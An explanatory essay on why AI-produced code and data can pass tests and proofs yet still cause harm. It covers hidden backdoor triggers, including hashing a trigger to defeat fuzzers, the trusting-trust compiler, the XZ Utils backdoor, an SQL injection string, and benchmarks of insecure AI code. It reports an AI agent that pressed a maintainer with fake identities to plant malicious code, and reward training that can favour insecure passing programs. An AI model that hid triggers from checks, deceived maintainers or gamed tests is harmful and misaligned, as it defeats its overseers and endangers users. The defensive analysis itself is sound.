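# AI outputs that pass verification but still carry harm

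## What a passing check establishes and what it leaves open

People who have an AI system write a program, prove a theorem or prepare training data rarely read the whole result, and instead run a check on it. A test suite runs the program on prepared inputs and compares its outputs with the right answers, a proof checker checks each step of a formal proof, and a data filter removes items that match a list of faults. A checker is any procedure like these that accepts or rejects an output. The producer is the AI system or person that made the output, and the specification is the written statement of what the output must satisfy. A checker examines only certain properties of an output, so an output can pass and still cause unmeasured harm, which is damage done through a property the checker does not examine.

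*Intent Formalization* (2026) describes how heavily programming now relies on checks of this kind. When OpenAI's Codex began turning plain-language requests into code in 2021, a human was still the main author. Many developers now accept generated code with little or no review, so code that departs from what they meant can go unnoticed.

Some AI safety researchers propose using the first very powerful AI systems, whose aims nobody may be able to confirm, only for work whose results people can check. This is attractive because people can check a result without trusting the system that produced it. How well the proposal protects people depends on what a passing check does not establish.

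### A program that sorts a payroll

Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that sorts payroll records by salary. The specification requires only that the result contain the same records as the input, ordered from the lowest salary to the highest. The company runs the program on 200 old payroll files and finds all 200 results correct. The specification and the test still leave much of the program's behavior unconstrained.

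- The program may behave differently on a payroll that nobody tried. With ten records and 1,000 possible salaries there are 10^30 different inputs, and a machine that ran a million tests a second for a year would get through about 3 × 10^13 of them.
- It may write a copy of the payroll to a shared folder, or send one to an outside address, and then return a perfectly sorted list.
- It may take a second or an hour. Its running time may also vary with the salaries, so that someone who times it learns something about them.
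- It may put records with equal salaries in any order. Three clerks on the same pay can stand in six different orders, all of them correct, and the choice among such orders can carry a hidden message.

The general form needs three symbols. Write x for the task and y for the output. The checker computes V(x, y), which is 1 if it accepts and 0 if it rejects. The accepted set is everything that would pass:

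A(x) = { y : V(x, y) = 1 }

Harm is a separate function, H(y, c), where c is the context in which someone uses the output y. A pass rules out harm in context c only if H(y, c) = 0 for every y in A(x). It is not enough for the typical member to be harmless, because the pass alone gives no information about which member the producer delivered.

Whether an output that passes the check causes harm depends on the context. The order of the three clerks affects nobody if the company just prints the sorted list and files it, but it determines who gets a bonus if the company pays bonuses from the top of the list until the money runs out. Likewise, a running time that varies with the salaries leaks information only if someone outside can measure it.

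### Careless and deliberate producers

Suppose one in a million programs that pass the check is harmful in the company's context. A careless producer, which chooses among passing programs without regard to harm, delivers a harmful one about once in a million tasks. Over 10,000 tasks, the chance of at least one harmful program is about 1 percent. A producer that seeks harm can choose a harmful program every time, so all 10,000 could be harmful.

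A second check that removes 999 of every 1,000 harmful programs and keeps all the harmless ones would lower a careless producer's rate of harmful programs to about one in a billion. A deliberate producer's rate would not change, because it can choose from the harmful programs that remain. Reducing the number of harmful programs that pass therefore helps against carelessness, but it helps against intent only when none remain or they are so hard to find that the producer gives up.

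Both figures are idealised. The figure for a careless producer assumes that it picks evenly from the accepted programs. A language model repeats the habits of the code it learned from, so its true rate could be well above or below the share of accepted programs that are harmful. The figure for a deliberate producer is an upper limit. To reach it, the producer has to find a harmful program that passes, know enough about the context to tell what would do damage there, and expect that nobody will look beyond the check.

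Developers train many current AI systems on the verdicts of checkers. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Wei, proposes that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. One of his conditions for verifiability is that the check should track the quality of the solution as closely as possible. Where it does not, a harmful program and a harmless one that both pass earn the same reward. Training then does not discourage the harmful program, and can favour it if it is easier to write, even if nobody intended this.

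### Why checking can be cheap

Checking an output often takes far less work than producing it, because the producer has to search through many candidates while the checker examines only one. None of this would matter much if both took the same work, since people could then produce the output themselves.

Factoring is the standard example. RSA-260 is a 260-digit number, the product of two secret primes, from a list that the company RSA Security published in 1991 as a challenge. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X and claimed that it divides RSA-260. Anyone could confirm this with one division, although Lu said almost nothing about how he had found the number. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* guessed that he had sampled primes and tried them one at a time. Lu then published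 his method, which showed that the guess was wrong. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), he had run a known algorithm, the general number field sieve, on graphics processors for about 4,900 processor-days at an estimated cost of $414,000, and AI coding agents had helped write and tune the software. The division confirms the factor whichever method produced it.

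Other factorings also took far more computation to find than to confirm, since confirming each one takes a single multiplication. The French research team CARAMBA, which announced the factors of the smaller RSA-250 in 2020, estimated that finding them took roughly 2,700 years of work for a single processor core. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026) reported that Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, factored the larger RSA-896 the same month as Lu's result, with help from the company's model Claude, in ten days and about 30 processor-years.

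Factoring also shows that harm may have little to do with how many answers a check accepts. RSA-260 has only one right answer, apart from the order of the two primes, so the producer has no freedom in what to output. The factors of an old challenge number hurt nobody, but the factors of a key that a bank still uses would pass the same check and let whoever holds them read the bank's messages. Weis noted that older 1,024-bit keys are coming within reach of anyone with a large data centre.

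Most tasks do not come with a check as convenient as multiplication, but a producer can often supply one. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that return each answer with a witness, which is evidence that lets a simple checker confirm that the answer is right for the given input. Its first example is the problem of deciding whether the points of a graph can be coloured red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and the user has to trust it. A certifying program that answers yes also returns the colouring, and the checker confirms that the two ends of each line have different colours. If the answer is no, the program returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Such a loop cannot be coloured, because colours have to alternate around it and the starting point would need both.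 The user does not have to know why every graph without a valid colouring contains such a loop, or how the program found it.

The payroll program could do the same by returning each record's position in the original file along with the sorted list. The checker then confirms that every position occurs once, that the records match, and that no salary is smaller than the one before it. For 1,000 records, the last step takes 999 comparisons, while a standard sorting method takes roughly 9,000. The test suite covered only 200 old payrolls, but the company can run this check on every payroll it processes, so a wrongly sorted list would fail the day it was produced.

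The witness does not restrict the other freedoms on the list, which are copies sent elsewhere, running time and the order of ties. A witness can also add freedom. In the colouring example the answer is a single bit, but if the graph is in ten separate pieces, the checker accepts any of at least 1,024 valid colourings, because each piece can swap red and green independently.

Checking is not always quick. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it, and that a new diet takes a minute to propose and years to test. He also writes that a layperson can quickly verify that a website such as Instagram works properly, but this example is less convincing. The check is quick partly because it covers only whether the pages load and the buttons respond, and a site that passes could still be copying every private message to a third party.

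Hard cases are less of an obstacle than they seem, because a buyer who cannot tell whether a program will ever finish running can refuse it and ask for one that clearly will. A property such as "does nothing harmful on any input" is harder to check because it covers every possible input. Two factors are enough to prove that a number is composite, but there may be no similarly short proof that a program is harmless.

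### Tests, static analysis and proofs

Checks on programs differ in which inputs and which properties they cover. A test suite covers the inputs someone ran and, on those inputs, whatever the tests compare. McConnell and colleagues repeat the common objection that tests can reveal errors but never show that there are none, and cite a version of the Pentium chip that was sold with an incomplete lookup table in its division hardware. Assertions, which are conditions a program checks while it runs, are limited in the same way because they catch violations only on the paths an execution takes.

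Static analysis examines the text of a program without running it. The simplest kind is type checking, which catches mistakes such as adding a name to a salary. More elaborate analysers look for known patterns of flaw along all paths through the code, including paths that no test has taken. No program can determine everything about how every other program will behave, so analysers have to approximate, and they either miss some real flaws or flag sound code. They also detect only the kinds of flaw they were built to find, and most were not built to detect that a program sends the payroll to the wrong address.

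A machine-checked proof covers every input that meets its stated assumptions, which no number of tests can do, but it covers only the stated property. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) states that a checked proof establishes correctness relative to the formal contract and its assumptions. McConnell and colleagues add that, strictly speaking, a complete argument would also have to verify the compiler, the operating system and the processor.

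| Check | Inputs covered | Properties covered | Left open in the payroll program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Those someone ran | What each test compares | Other payrolls, copies sent elsewhere |
| Static analysis | All, approximately | A fixed list of flaws | Whether the order is right, flaws not on the list |
| Witness with each result | Each one as it arises | The correctness of that result | Copies sent elsewhere, running time, order of ties |
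| Machine-checked proof | All that meet the assumptions | The specification as written | Whatever the specification omits |

A proof may cover a specification rather than the code written from it. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a single-author case study of online banking code generated by an AI assistant, the proofs concern the specification and the runtime assertions concern the executions the author observed. The author acknowledges that neither establishes that the generated code implements the specification. A reader who heard only that the project included proofs could easily assume that they did.

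### Unmeasured harm and checker error

A checker can also be wrong. Suppose the company's test script compares salaries as text instead of numbers. Text sorts character by character, so "31000" comes before "9500", and the script wrongly accepts a list that puts the better-paid clerk first. This is checker error, in which a wrong output passes on a point that the checker did examine. A bug in the core program of a proof assistant would be another example.

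A better checker, or a second one written by someone else, can remedy checker error but not harm that the check doesn't measure. If the payroll program sorts correctly but also sends a copy of the data to an outsider, two flawless sorting checkers will accept it. To prevent the harm, someone has to add a property to the specification, narrow the set of accepted outputs, or change the context so that what the specification leaves open no longer matters.

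Whether a program's failure is unmeasured harm or makes the report on it false depends on how the result of the check was stated. "The program returned the right list for these 200 files" can be true even if the program fails on the next file, and that failure is then unmeasured harm. The same failure makes the report false if the company wrote that "the program sorts payrolls", so the narrower statement is safer to rely on.

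A weak specification is easy to mistake for a checker error. If the words "the same records" were removed from the payroll specification, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, since an empty list is in order. A proof checker that accepted this program would have made no mistake. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) warns that when an AI system generates both the code and its formal specification, the code may verify against a specification too weak to capture the requirement.

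*Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which evaluates how faithfully AI systems turn informal requirements into formal ones, defines faithfulness by comparing the input-output pairs that each specification accepts. The formal specification is sound if it accepts only pairs that the informal one accepts, and complete if it accepts all of them. An unsound specification can let a wrong program verify, which is how the empty-list program gets through, and an incomplete one can cause a correct program to fail. But the payroll can still be unsafe when both specifications accept exactly the same pairs. Both accept every order of the three equally paid clerks, and a copy sent to an outside address is not part of any input-output pair, so comparing the accepted pairs would not reveal the harm.

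## Backdoors in code that passes its tests

A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately hides in a program or another artifact, and a trigger is the input or condition that activates it. Suppose the payroll program sorts every file correctly unless the file contains the employee code QX7-41LM, in which case it moves that employee to the top of the list. The company pays bonuses from the top of the list down. None of the 200 old payrolls contains the code, so all 200 tests pass. Months later, somebody with access to the personnel system registers an accomplice under the code, who then collects a bonus.

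### The odds of hitting a trigger by chance

A trigger of k bits is one particular value out of 2^k. Eight characters at eight bits each make k = 64. If a test puts a random value in the right place, it hits the trigger with probability 2^−k and misses it with probability 1 − 2^−k. N independent tests all miss with probability (1 − 2^−k)^N, so the chance that at least one of them hits is

P = 1 − (1 − 2^−k)^N

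When N is much smaller than 2^k, the chance that N random tests find a k-bit trigger is about N/2^k. For a 64-bit trigger and a billion tests, that is 10^9 / (1.8 × 10^19), or about 5 in 100 billion. For an even chance of finding the trigger, the company would need about 1.3 × 10^19 tests, which would take roughly 400,000 years at a million tests a second. Putting 1,000 random employee codes in each test file raises the chance for a billion tests a thousandfold, to about 5 in 100 million. The producer can more than undo that improvement by making the trigger two characters longer.

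Random testing can find a backdoor if its trigger is short. A billion random tests have about a 61 percent chance of hitting a 30-bit trigger and are practically certain to hit a 20-bit one.

The formula overstates the tester's chance of catching the backdoor, because it assumes random test files and real ones are not random. Old payrolls contain only codes that the company has already issued, so a producer that knows this can choose an unissued code as the trigger. But the attacker also has to get the trigger into a real payroll. If the company rejects codes that don't fit its numbering scheme before the file reaches the program, a trigger outside the scheme will never activate the backdoor.

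The company can also check each result as it arrives. The witness check for sorted lists would catch this backdoor the first time the backdoor put a better-paid employee at the top. A producer that expected such a check could instead leave the list correct and use the trigger to send a copy of the payroll to an outside address.

### Tools that look inside the program

Unlike random testing, coverage-guided fuzzing uses information about how the program runs. This automatic testing method records which parts of the program each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new parts, and makes small changes to them. If the payroll program compares each code with the trigger one character at a time, a code with the correct first character gets the program one step further, so the fuzzer keeps that code. Trying every value for one character before moving to the next takes at most 2,048 attempts,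 instead of up to 2^64.

Symbolic execution runs the program with unknowns in place of the input and collects the conditions that lead to each branch. The branch that moves the favoured employee runs only when the input code equals QX7-41LM. A solver finds that value at once, and a person reading the source would also find it.

These methods work because the program contains the trigger in a usable form. A producer can avoid that with a cryptographic hash, a function that is easy to compute but nobody knows how to reverse except by guessing inputs. The program then stores only the trigger's hash and compares it with the hash of each employee code. A nearly correct code gives an unrelated hash, so the fuzzer makes no gradual progress, and the solver would have to reverse the hash. A person reading the program sees a number that doesn't reveal the code. Guessing can still find a short trigger,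 but a long one would take too many guesses.

The hash hides which input activates the branch, but the branch is still in the program. A reader can see that the program hashes employee codes and does something different on a match, and a coverage report will list the lines that no test has run. A sorting program needs neither the hashing nor the untested lines, so the company can refuse it without learning the trigger. These signs are weaker evidence in a large system, where login code normally hashes passwords and tests never run much of the error handling.

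### Refusing code that resists analysis

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No tool can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

The same reasoning applies to sending out the payroll. If a tool could always tell whether a program ever does this, it could also determine whether any program P finishes. It would only need to check a new program that simulates P in isolation and then sends the payroll, because the new program sends the payroll if and only if P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

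The company can do without such a tool by refusing any program it cannot show to be safe and asking for a simpler one. For sorting, a sorting network is simple enough. It is a fixed list of instructions, each of which compares the salaries at two given positions and swaps the records if they are in the wrong order. No instruction can look for a particular employee or send a file anywhere. By the zero-one principle, a network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones also sorts every other sequence. To see why, suppose a network leaves some larger number u ahead of a smaller one. Replace every number that is at least u with 1 and every other number with 0. The swaps depend only on order, so the network now leaves a 1 ahead of a 0, and a test on zeros and ones would have revealed the fault. For ten records there are 1,024 such tests, and a network that passes them all will correctly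 sort any of the 10^30 possible payrolls.

Most software cannot be written in such a restricted form. A web server, for example, has to read messages from strangers and act differently depending on what they contain. Reviewers can still require short functions, an explanation for every unusual constant, and no network access unless the task needs it. These rules help only if reviewers reject code they cannot understand.

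### Errors in patches that pass

Ordinary mistakes give some idea of how much real test suites can miss. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) studied the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real issues in 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, an AI system writes a patch, and hidden tests check whether it resolves the issue. In the median task, one test checks the fix and 50 others check that the patch has not broken anything else.

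For each issue, an AI agent with access to the developers' fix, the faulty code and the tests wrote a formal specification of the correct behaviour. It then translated the fixed and faulty code into a language that a verifier can handle. Verifying every function the fix calls would have been too much work, so the agent wrote assumptions about those functions, and fuzzers ran the real functions to look for violations.

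In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib was cutting off parts of some histograms. The specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each side of the box to touch a point. Without the second condition, a program that drew an enormous box would satisfy the specification.

A specification entered the benchmark only if the verifier accepted the fixed code and rejected the faulty code. The verifier also had to reject most copies of the fixed code altered by one small change each. Other AI agents then tried to write a wrong program that would verify against the specification, or to find an input on which the specification and the real code differed.

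Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, working without any of these specifications, passed the hidden tests on 425 of the 500 issues (85.0 percent). An AI auditor then wrote new tests for each passing patch. A new test counted against a patch only if the developers' fix passed it and Claude's patch failed. After the audit, 291 issues (58.2 percent) still had a passing patch. The audit had overturned 134 patches, about 32 percent of the 425 that had passed. Ma and colleagues give this share as 26.8 percent, but that figure is the drop in percentage points across all 500 issues.

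Nothing suggests that Claude introduced these errors on purpose, and some may not be errors, since a patch can differ from the developers' fix on a point that the issue left open. The result still shows that code can pass a professional project's tests and behave differently from the intended fix on inputs that a determined auditor can find. It does not measure how well the same audit would find a backdoor, because the auditor had a correct fix to compare against and was looking for mistakes that nobody had tried to hide.

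Formal specifications left much less room for backdoors. When Claude received the benchmark's formal specification, about 95 percent of its patches passed the hidden tests, and the figure fell by only 0.9 points when the code also had to pass formal verification. With a structured specification in plain English instead, 97.8 percent passed the tests, but only 80.0 percent also passed the auditor's check. The two checks differ because verification covers every input under the stated assumptions, while the auditor only searches for a bad input.

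Claude did no better than before when it had to write its own formal specification. When it wrote specifications as a separate task, only 56 percent passed an audit, and those that failed usually left out some of the functions involved. A backdoor in an omitted function would not stop the rest from verifying. In a second benchmark with larger patches, 22 of 266 tasks could not have this kind of specification because the patches changed something other than return values. Most of these patches only renamed or moved code, but others changed side effects, which are actions such as sending out a payroll.

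### A compiler that restores its own backdoor

Tests, proofs and reviews of source code also rely on the compiler to translate the source faithfully into the code that the computer runs. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described how a compiler could add a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source.

Thompson, who worked on the Unix operating system, first changed the compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and compiled it into a version that accepted a password known to Thompson as well as each user's real one. The source of the login program stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen the change. He therefore added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new compiler. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source,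 and the compiled compiler would put them back every time somebody used it to rebuild the compiler from the clean source.

Thompson concluded that no amount of source-level checking protects people from untrusted code. In verification, the compiler is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a result to hold but is not itself checked.

*Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) reproduces Thompson's original program, which he had finished by June 1975 and kept ever since. The program consists of only 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. It did nothing when a user asked the compiler to print its intermediate text, where someone might have noticed the addition. Another Unix group, PWB, took a copy of the altered compiler without knowing what was in it. Its members noticed something was wrong because a bug made the compiler slightly larger each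 time it compiled itself.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) gives a method for detecting a compiler with a backdoor that restores itself when the compiler is recompiled. Suppose a company has the source code of compiler A, and A's makers say they built A by compiling that source with A itself. The company compiles the same source with an unrelated compiler, T, to get a program B. The bytes of A and B will differ because different compilers produced them, but if A has no such backdoor, both programs carry out the same instructions and must translate any given text in the same way. The company then compiles the source again with B and compares the result with A. The two files match bit for bit if A has no such backdoor, and differ if it has one, because the new copy lacks it.

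The method needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. Wheeler explains in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that T could even be malicious, provided its own backdoor does not react to the source of A. The attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose T after the attack. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a Lisp compiler that he had corrupted on purpose.

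A match means the source code accurately describes the compiler, so somebody still has to read the source. Wheeler gives the example of a 2015 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio. When it compiled a program, it quietly inserted calls that report usage data. His method would not normally detect that.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

Thompson's compiler never spread beyond the group that had copied it, but a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, reached public releases in 2024. Whoever was behind it used the name Jia Tan. According to *Closing the Chain* (2025), Jia Tan sent a patch to the project's mailing list in April 2022. Accounts that were probably fake then pressed the maintainer, Lasse Collin, for several months to share control of the project. After joining the project, Jia Tan became its main contact for oss-fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source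 software.

The target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH does not use the compression library directly. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) explains that several Linux distributions modify OpenSSH to notify systemd, the program that starts and manages services, and that systemd depends on the library. Code in the library could therefore run inside the OpenSSH server.

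*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) recounts that Jia Tan added two compressed files to the project's test data in February 2024 and released version 5.6.0 the next day. The files looked like samples for testing decompression but held the backdoor in disguised form. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, pointed out that no test in that version used them. The line that started unpacking them was only in the release archive, so a reviewer who read the public repository would not have seen it. Anyone who compared the archive with the repository could have found it.

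The backdoor was hard to notice because it entered the library only when someone was building a package for certain kinds of Linux, and it stayed inactive under some debugging tools. Its trigger was harder to find than a hashed employee code. According to LWN, a news site about Linux, the backdoor looked for a command inside a login certificate and checked whether the attacker's private key had signed it. This check needs only the matching public key, which cannot create signatures, so even testers who understood every line could not have activated the backdoor. Patrakov (2024), replying to Freund on the same mailing list, passed on a preliminary analysis by Filippo Valsorda that the signature also covered the server's own key. An attack recorded on one server would therefore not have worked on another.

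Freund, a software developer who wrote that he was not a security researcher, found the backdoor through its side effects. Logins on his Debian test systems were using too much processor time, and a tool for detecting memory errors was reporting faults in the library. A failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new version and 0.3 seconds without it. He traced the delay to the library and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before most distributions had adopted the affected versions. Tests that only compared compressed files with the correct output would still have passed.

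AI systems may reduce the effort such searches take. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could recognise the backdoor from the differences between version 5.6.0 of the compiled library and an earlier version. GPT-5 summarised the changed functions and, from those summaries, classified the changes as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini classified the changes as harmless when it used its own summaries, but as malicious when it used GPT-5's. The attack had been public for more than a year by then, so GPT-5's training data may have included descriptions of it.

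### What AI systems have done

People planted both of these backdoors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The agent used fake identities to press the project's maintainer, who refused. The institute had given the agent open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and it could not establish whether the agent believed it was acting in the real world. The agent was attacking a stranger's project to complete its assigned task, so the incident is not direct evidence that an AI system would hide a trigger in code its own user had asked it to write.

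## Security flaws in working code written by AI

AI systems also write dangerous code when nobody asks for it and with no sign of intent. A vulnerability is a flaw, intended or not, that lets an attacker make software do something its owner does not want. The SWE-PROOF audit exposed faulty patches that gave wrong results on untested inputs. A vulnerable program, by contrast, can give every honest user the right result, so even a thorough test of those results may miss the flaw.

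### Why tests of normal use miss vulnerabilities

Suppose the payroll company asks an AI system for a web page on which branch managers look up their own staff by surname. The program pastes whatever the manager types into a database command. For the manager of branch 12 and the surname Garcia, the command ends with this condition:

`WHERE branch = 12 AND surname = 'Garcia'`

The page returns the right records for Garcia, Chen and every other ordinary name. Now suppose a manager types `x' OR 'a' = 'a` into the box. The apostrophe after the x ends the surname, and the database reads the rest as part of the command:

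`WHERE branch = 12 AND surname = 'x' OR 'a' = 'a'`

The database returns every record that meets either half of this condition. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the manager gets the records of everyone in the company.

The usual fix is to send the database a command with an empty slot and send the surname separately, so that the database never treats the surname as part of the command. The flawed and fixed versions of the page return the same records for ordinary names, so a test suite that compares those records would pass both. A tester who tried O'Brien would get an error from the flawed version and might discover the problem by accident.

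Functional tests check that the permitted uses of a program work, whereas security tests check that forbidden uses fail. A specification normally describes the permitted uses and omits most of the forbidden ones. An SQL injection flaw that can be triggered with an apostrophe is much easier to find than a backdoor with a long secret trigger, because attackers and testers both know the technique. One test would expose the flaw, but only if someone thinks to run it.

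Security tests alone are not enough either, because a page that never returned any records would pass all of them. Researchers therefore count the programs that pass both functional and security tests.

### What current models write

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. They removed the code around each flaw and asked a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) to write it again. Depending on the task, the agent filled in a function, wrote whole files or rebuilt a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked, and attacked it while it ran.

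Many older tests for these flaws only inspected the text of the code, so a program could sometimes pass them by including the right comments. Five security experts rewrote the tests with help from an AI agent. The new tests had to accept the repaired code and reject the original, even when the original contained the repair as a comment.

Between 73.6 and 91.3 percent of the programs worked, depending on the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of programs that both worked and withstood the attack, at 25.1 percent, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 24.7 percent. On 252 of the 450 tasks, no model wrote a program that passed both sets of tests. Some of the authors belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and was also evaluated on them, ranking in the middle.

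In one task, the agent had to write an import function for files in YAML, a text format for data. Kimi K3 wrote 207 lines of code and 33 checks of its own. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The YAML reader it chose creates any kind of program object named in a file, which gives a stranger who uploads a file far too much control. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted reader and passed both sets of tests.

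The models did best on memory errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, where 34.3 percent of attempts worked and were secure. On tasks where the danger was exposing information, only 0.7 percent did. Wu and colleagues point out that careful programmers routinely check the limits of a memory block, whereas a rule about which data a page may reveal appears nowhere in the code or the instructions. It may be unfair to judge a model's skill by whether it follows a rule that nobody gave it, but the leak harms the company either way.

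### Copying flaws from nearby code

Much professional programming involves adding to existing software that already has flaws. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed the code at 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory error had once occurred. Each project also contained code elsewhere that did a similar job. The researchers prepared two copies of each project, one in which the similar code was secure and one in which it lacked the necessary safeguard, and gave agents the same instructions in both.

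All five models tested, including the recent Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The average drop was 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91 percent to 42 percent. Code counted as working if the project could be built with it, so some of these programs may not have worked as intended.

The effect was smaller when agents did not need the existing code. In a second experiment, three models wrote 96 web applications in folders next to unrelated applications. Insecure applications nearby lowered the share of new applications that both worked and were secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

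The models could often find the flaws they had just written. When Sun and colleagues asked them to review flawed C and C++ code, GPT-6 Astra identified the flaw in 75.8 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 64.2 percent. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, the models cited similar code elsewhere in the project in about three-quarters of their answers. Changing the similar code changed the result, which supports this explanation, although a model's account of its own choices may be wrong.

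The models rarely mentioned these flaws to the user unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned a possible flaw when delivering 11.8 percent of its vulnerable programs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Asking for a separate review is an easy precaution, but the experiment did not measure how many false alarms it would raise, because the researchers asked only about code they knew to be flawed.

Sun and colleagues measured a single round of code writing. They expect the problem to grow over many rounds, because each copied flaw becomes another example to copy, and they note that an attacker could plant the first flaw. A planted flaw of a common kind would also be hard to tell from a mistake. If most working programs for a task already contain such a flaw, finding one is little evidence that the producer meant harm.

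### Why the published rates differ

*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 105 coding tasks, each based on a memory error that a human developer had introduced into one of 41 C and C++ projects. The agent received the project as it stood just before the error and a description of the feature the developer was adding. The best combination, the SWE-agent program running Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced code that was both correct and secure 23.8 percent of the time.

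That is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 24.7 percent on the newer benchmark, but only 46.7 percent of the Sonnet solutions were correct, compared with 89.1 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs. *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation* (Ren, 2026) proposes dividing the number of working but insecure programs by the number of all working programs, since people will trust programs that work. By that measure, about 49 percent of the working Sonnet solutions failed the security checks, compared with about 72 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

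These results don't show that the newer model is less careful. SecureVibeBench covers only memory errors, which were the easiest kind for models to avoid in the other benchmark. The two also judge security differently. Chen and colleagues ran an attack for the original flaw, then used a static analyser to look for new ones, and did not count a solution as secure if it raised a new warning. Static analysis tends to count too many flaws. When they examined 120 flagged programs by hand, about half had no vulnerability, and only about 11 percent definitely had one. Wu and colleagues counted only successful attacks, which confirm that a flaw exists. Their method tends to count too few flaws, because a failed attack doesn't rule out others.

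Both benchmarks also use only tasks where a serious flaw had already occurred. In SecureVibeBench, the original developer made the mistake every time, so the human score is necessarily zero. Neither benchmark estimates what share of all AI-written code is vulnerable.

In a third study, *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) had a different purpose, which was to find many different kinds of failure. They ran seven agent systems on Python tasks that called for secure code or the repair of a known flaw. In 170 of 1,030 runs (16.5 percent), they confirmed that the code passed the available functional checks but was still insecure. That rate is a poor guide to current agents, because the tasks were picked for that purpose and all seven systems used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model.

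In one case, an AI agent had to repair a program that built an operating-system command from outside text. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless text. In another case, three AI agents divided the work. The planner left out the requirement that file requests stay inside one folder, the programmer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the result after checking only that it was complete.

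A fair comparison between AI and human developers needs ordinary tasks that nobody selected for their flaws. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) used more than 20,000 issues from open-source Python projects. Llama 3.3, an older open model, introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities, roughly one for every 155 issues. The developers who originally resolved the same issues introduced 12, roughly one for every 1,750. On a smaller set of 2,294 issues, the newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced three and the developers introduced two, too few to show a difference between them.

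These rates are far lower than those in the benchmarks, mostly because ordinary bug fixes offer fewer chances to make a serious security mistake. The method was also strict, since Sajadi and colleagues examined a file only if at least two of three static analysers reported a new problem in it, and then confirmed each finding by hand. The comparison somewhat favours the developers, because their code was the final, merged version, while nobody had reviewed the models' code.

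### Rewards that cover only functional tests

Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many programs and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. A common version also penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the result is

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

Here p_old(y) and p_new(y) are the probabilities that the model writes program y before and after training, R(y) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is 1 for passing the functional tests and 0 otherwise, the formula multiplies the probability of every working program by the same factor, so the share of working programs that are secure does not change.

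Suppose that of every 100 programs a model initially writes, 10 work and are secure, 30 work but are insecure, and 60 fail. Suppose also that the factor e^(1/β) is 13.5.

| Out of 100 programs | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Reward for functional tests | 22.5 | 67.5 | 10 |
| Reward only for passing functional and security tests | 60 | 13.3 | 26.7 |

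When the reward uses only functional tests, the model improves greatly on the measure its developers watch, but the number of insecure programs that pass more than doubles. Adding security tests to the reward reverses this, but more programs then fail to work. Real training is more complicated because learning from one program changes how the model writes others. The model could become more careful in general, or it could learn to leave out safeguards that were never rewarded.

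A report by the security company Veracode, cited in Dhuri's *Specification Before Generation* (2026), fits the pattern. Across more than 100 models released over four years, the share of generated code that passed Veracode's security tests stayed near 56 percent. Wu and colleagues also suspect that the focus on passing tests causes the flaws, but they did not train any models to test this. In their audit of failed attempts, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability, which suggests that some of the flaws also come from the human code that models learn from.

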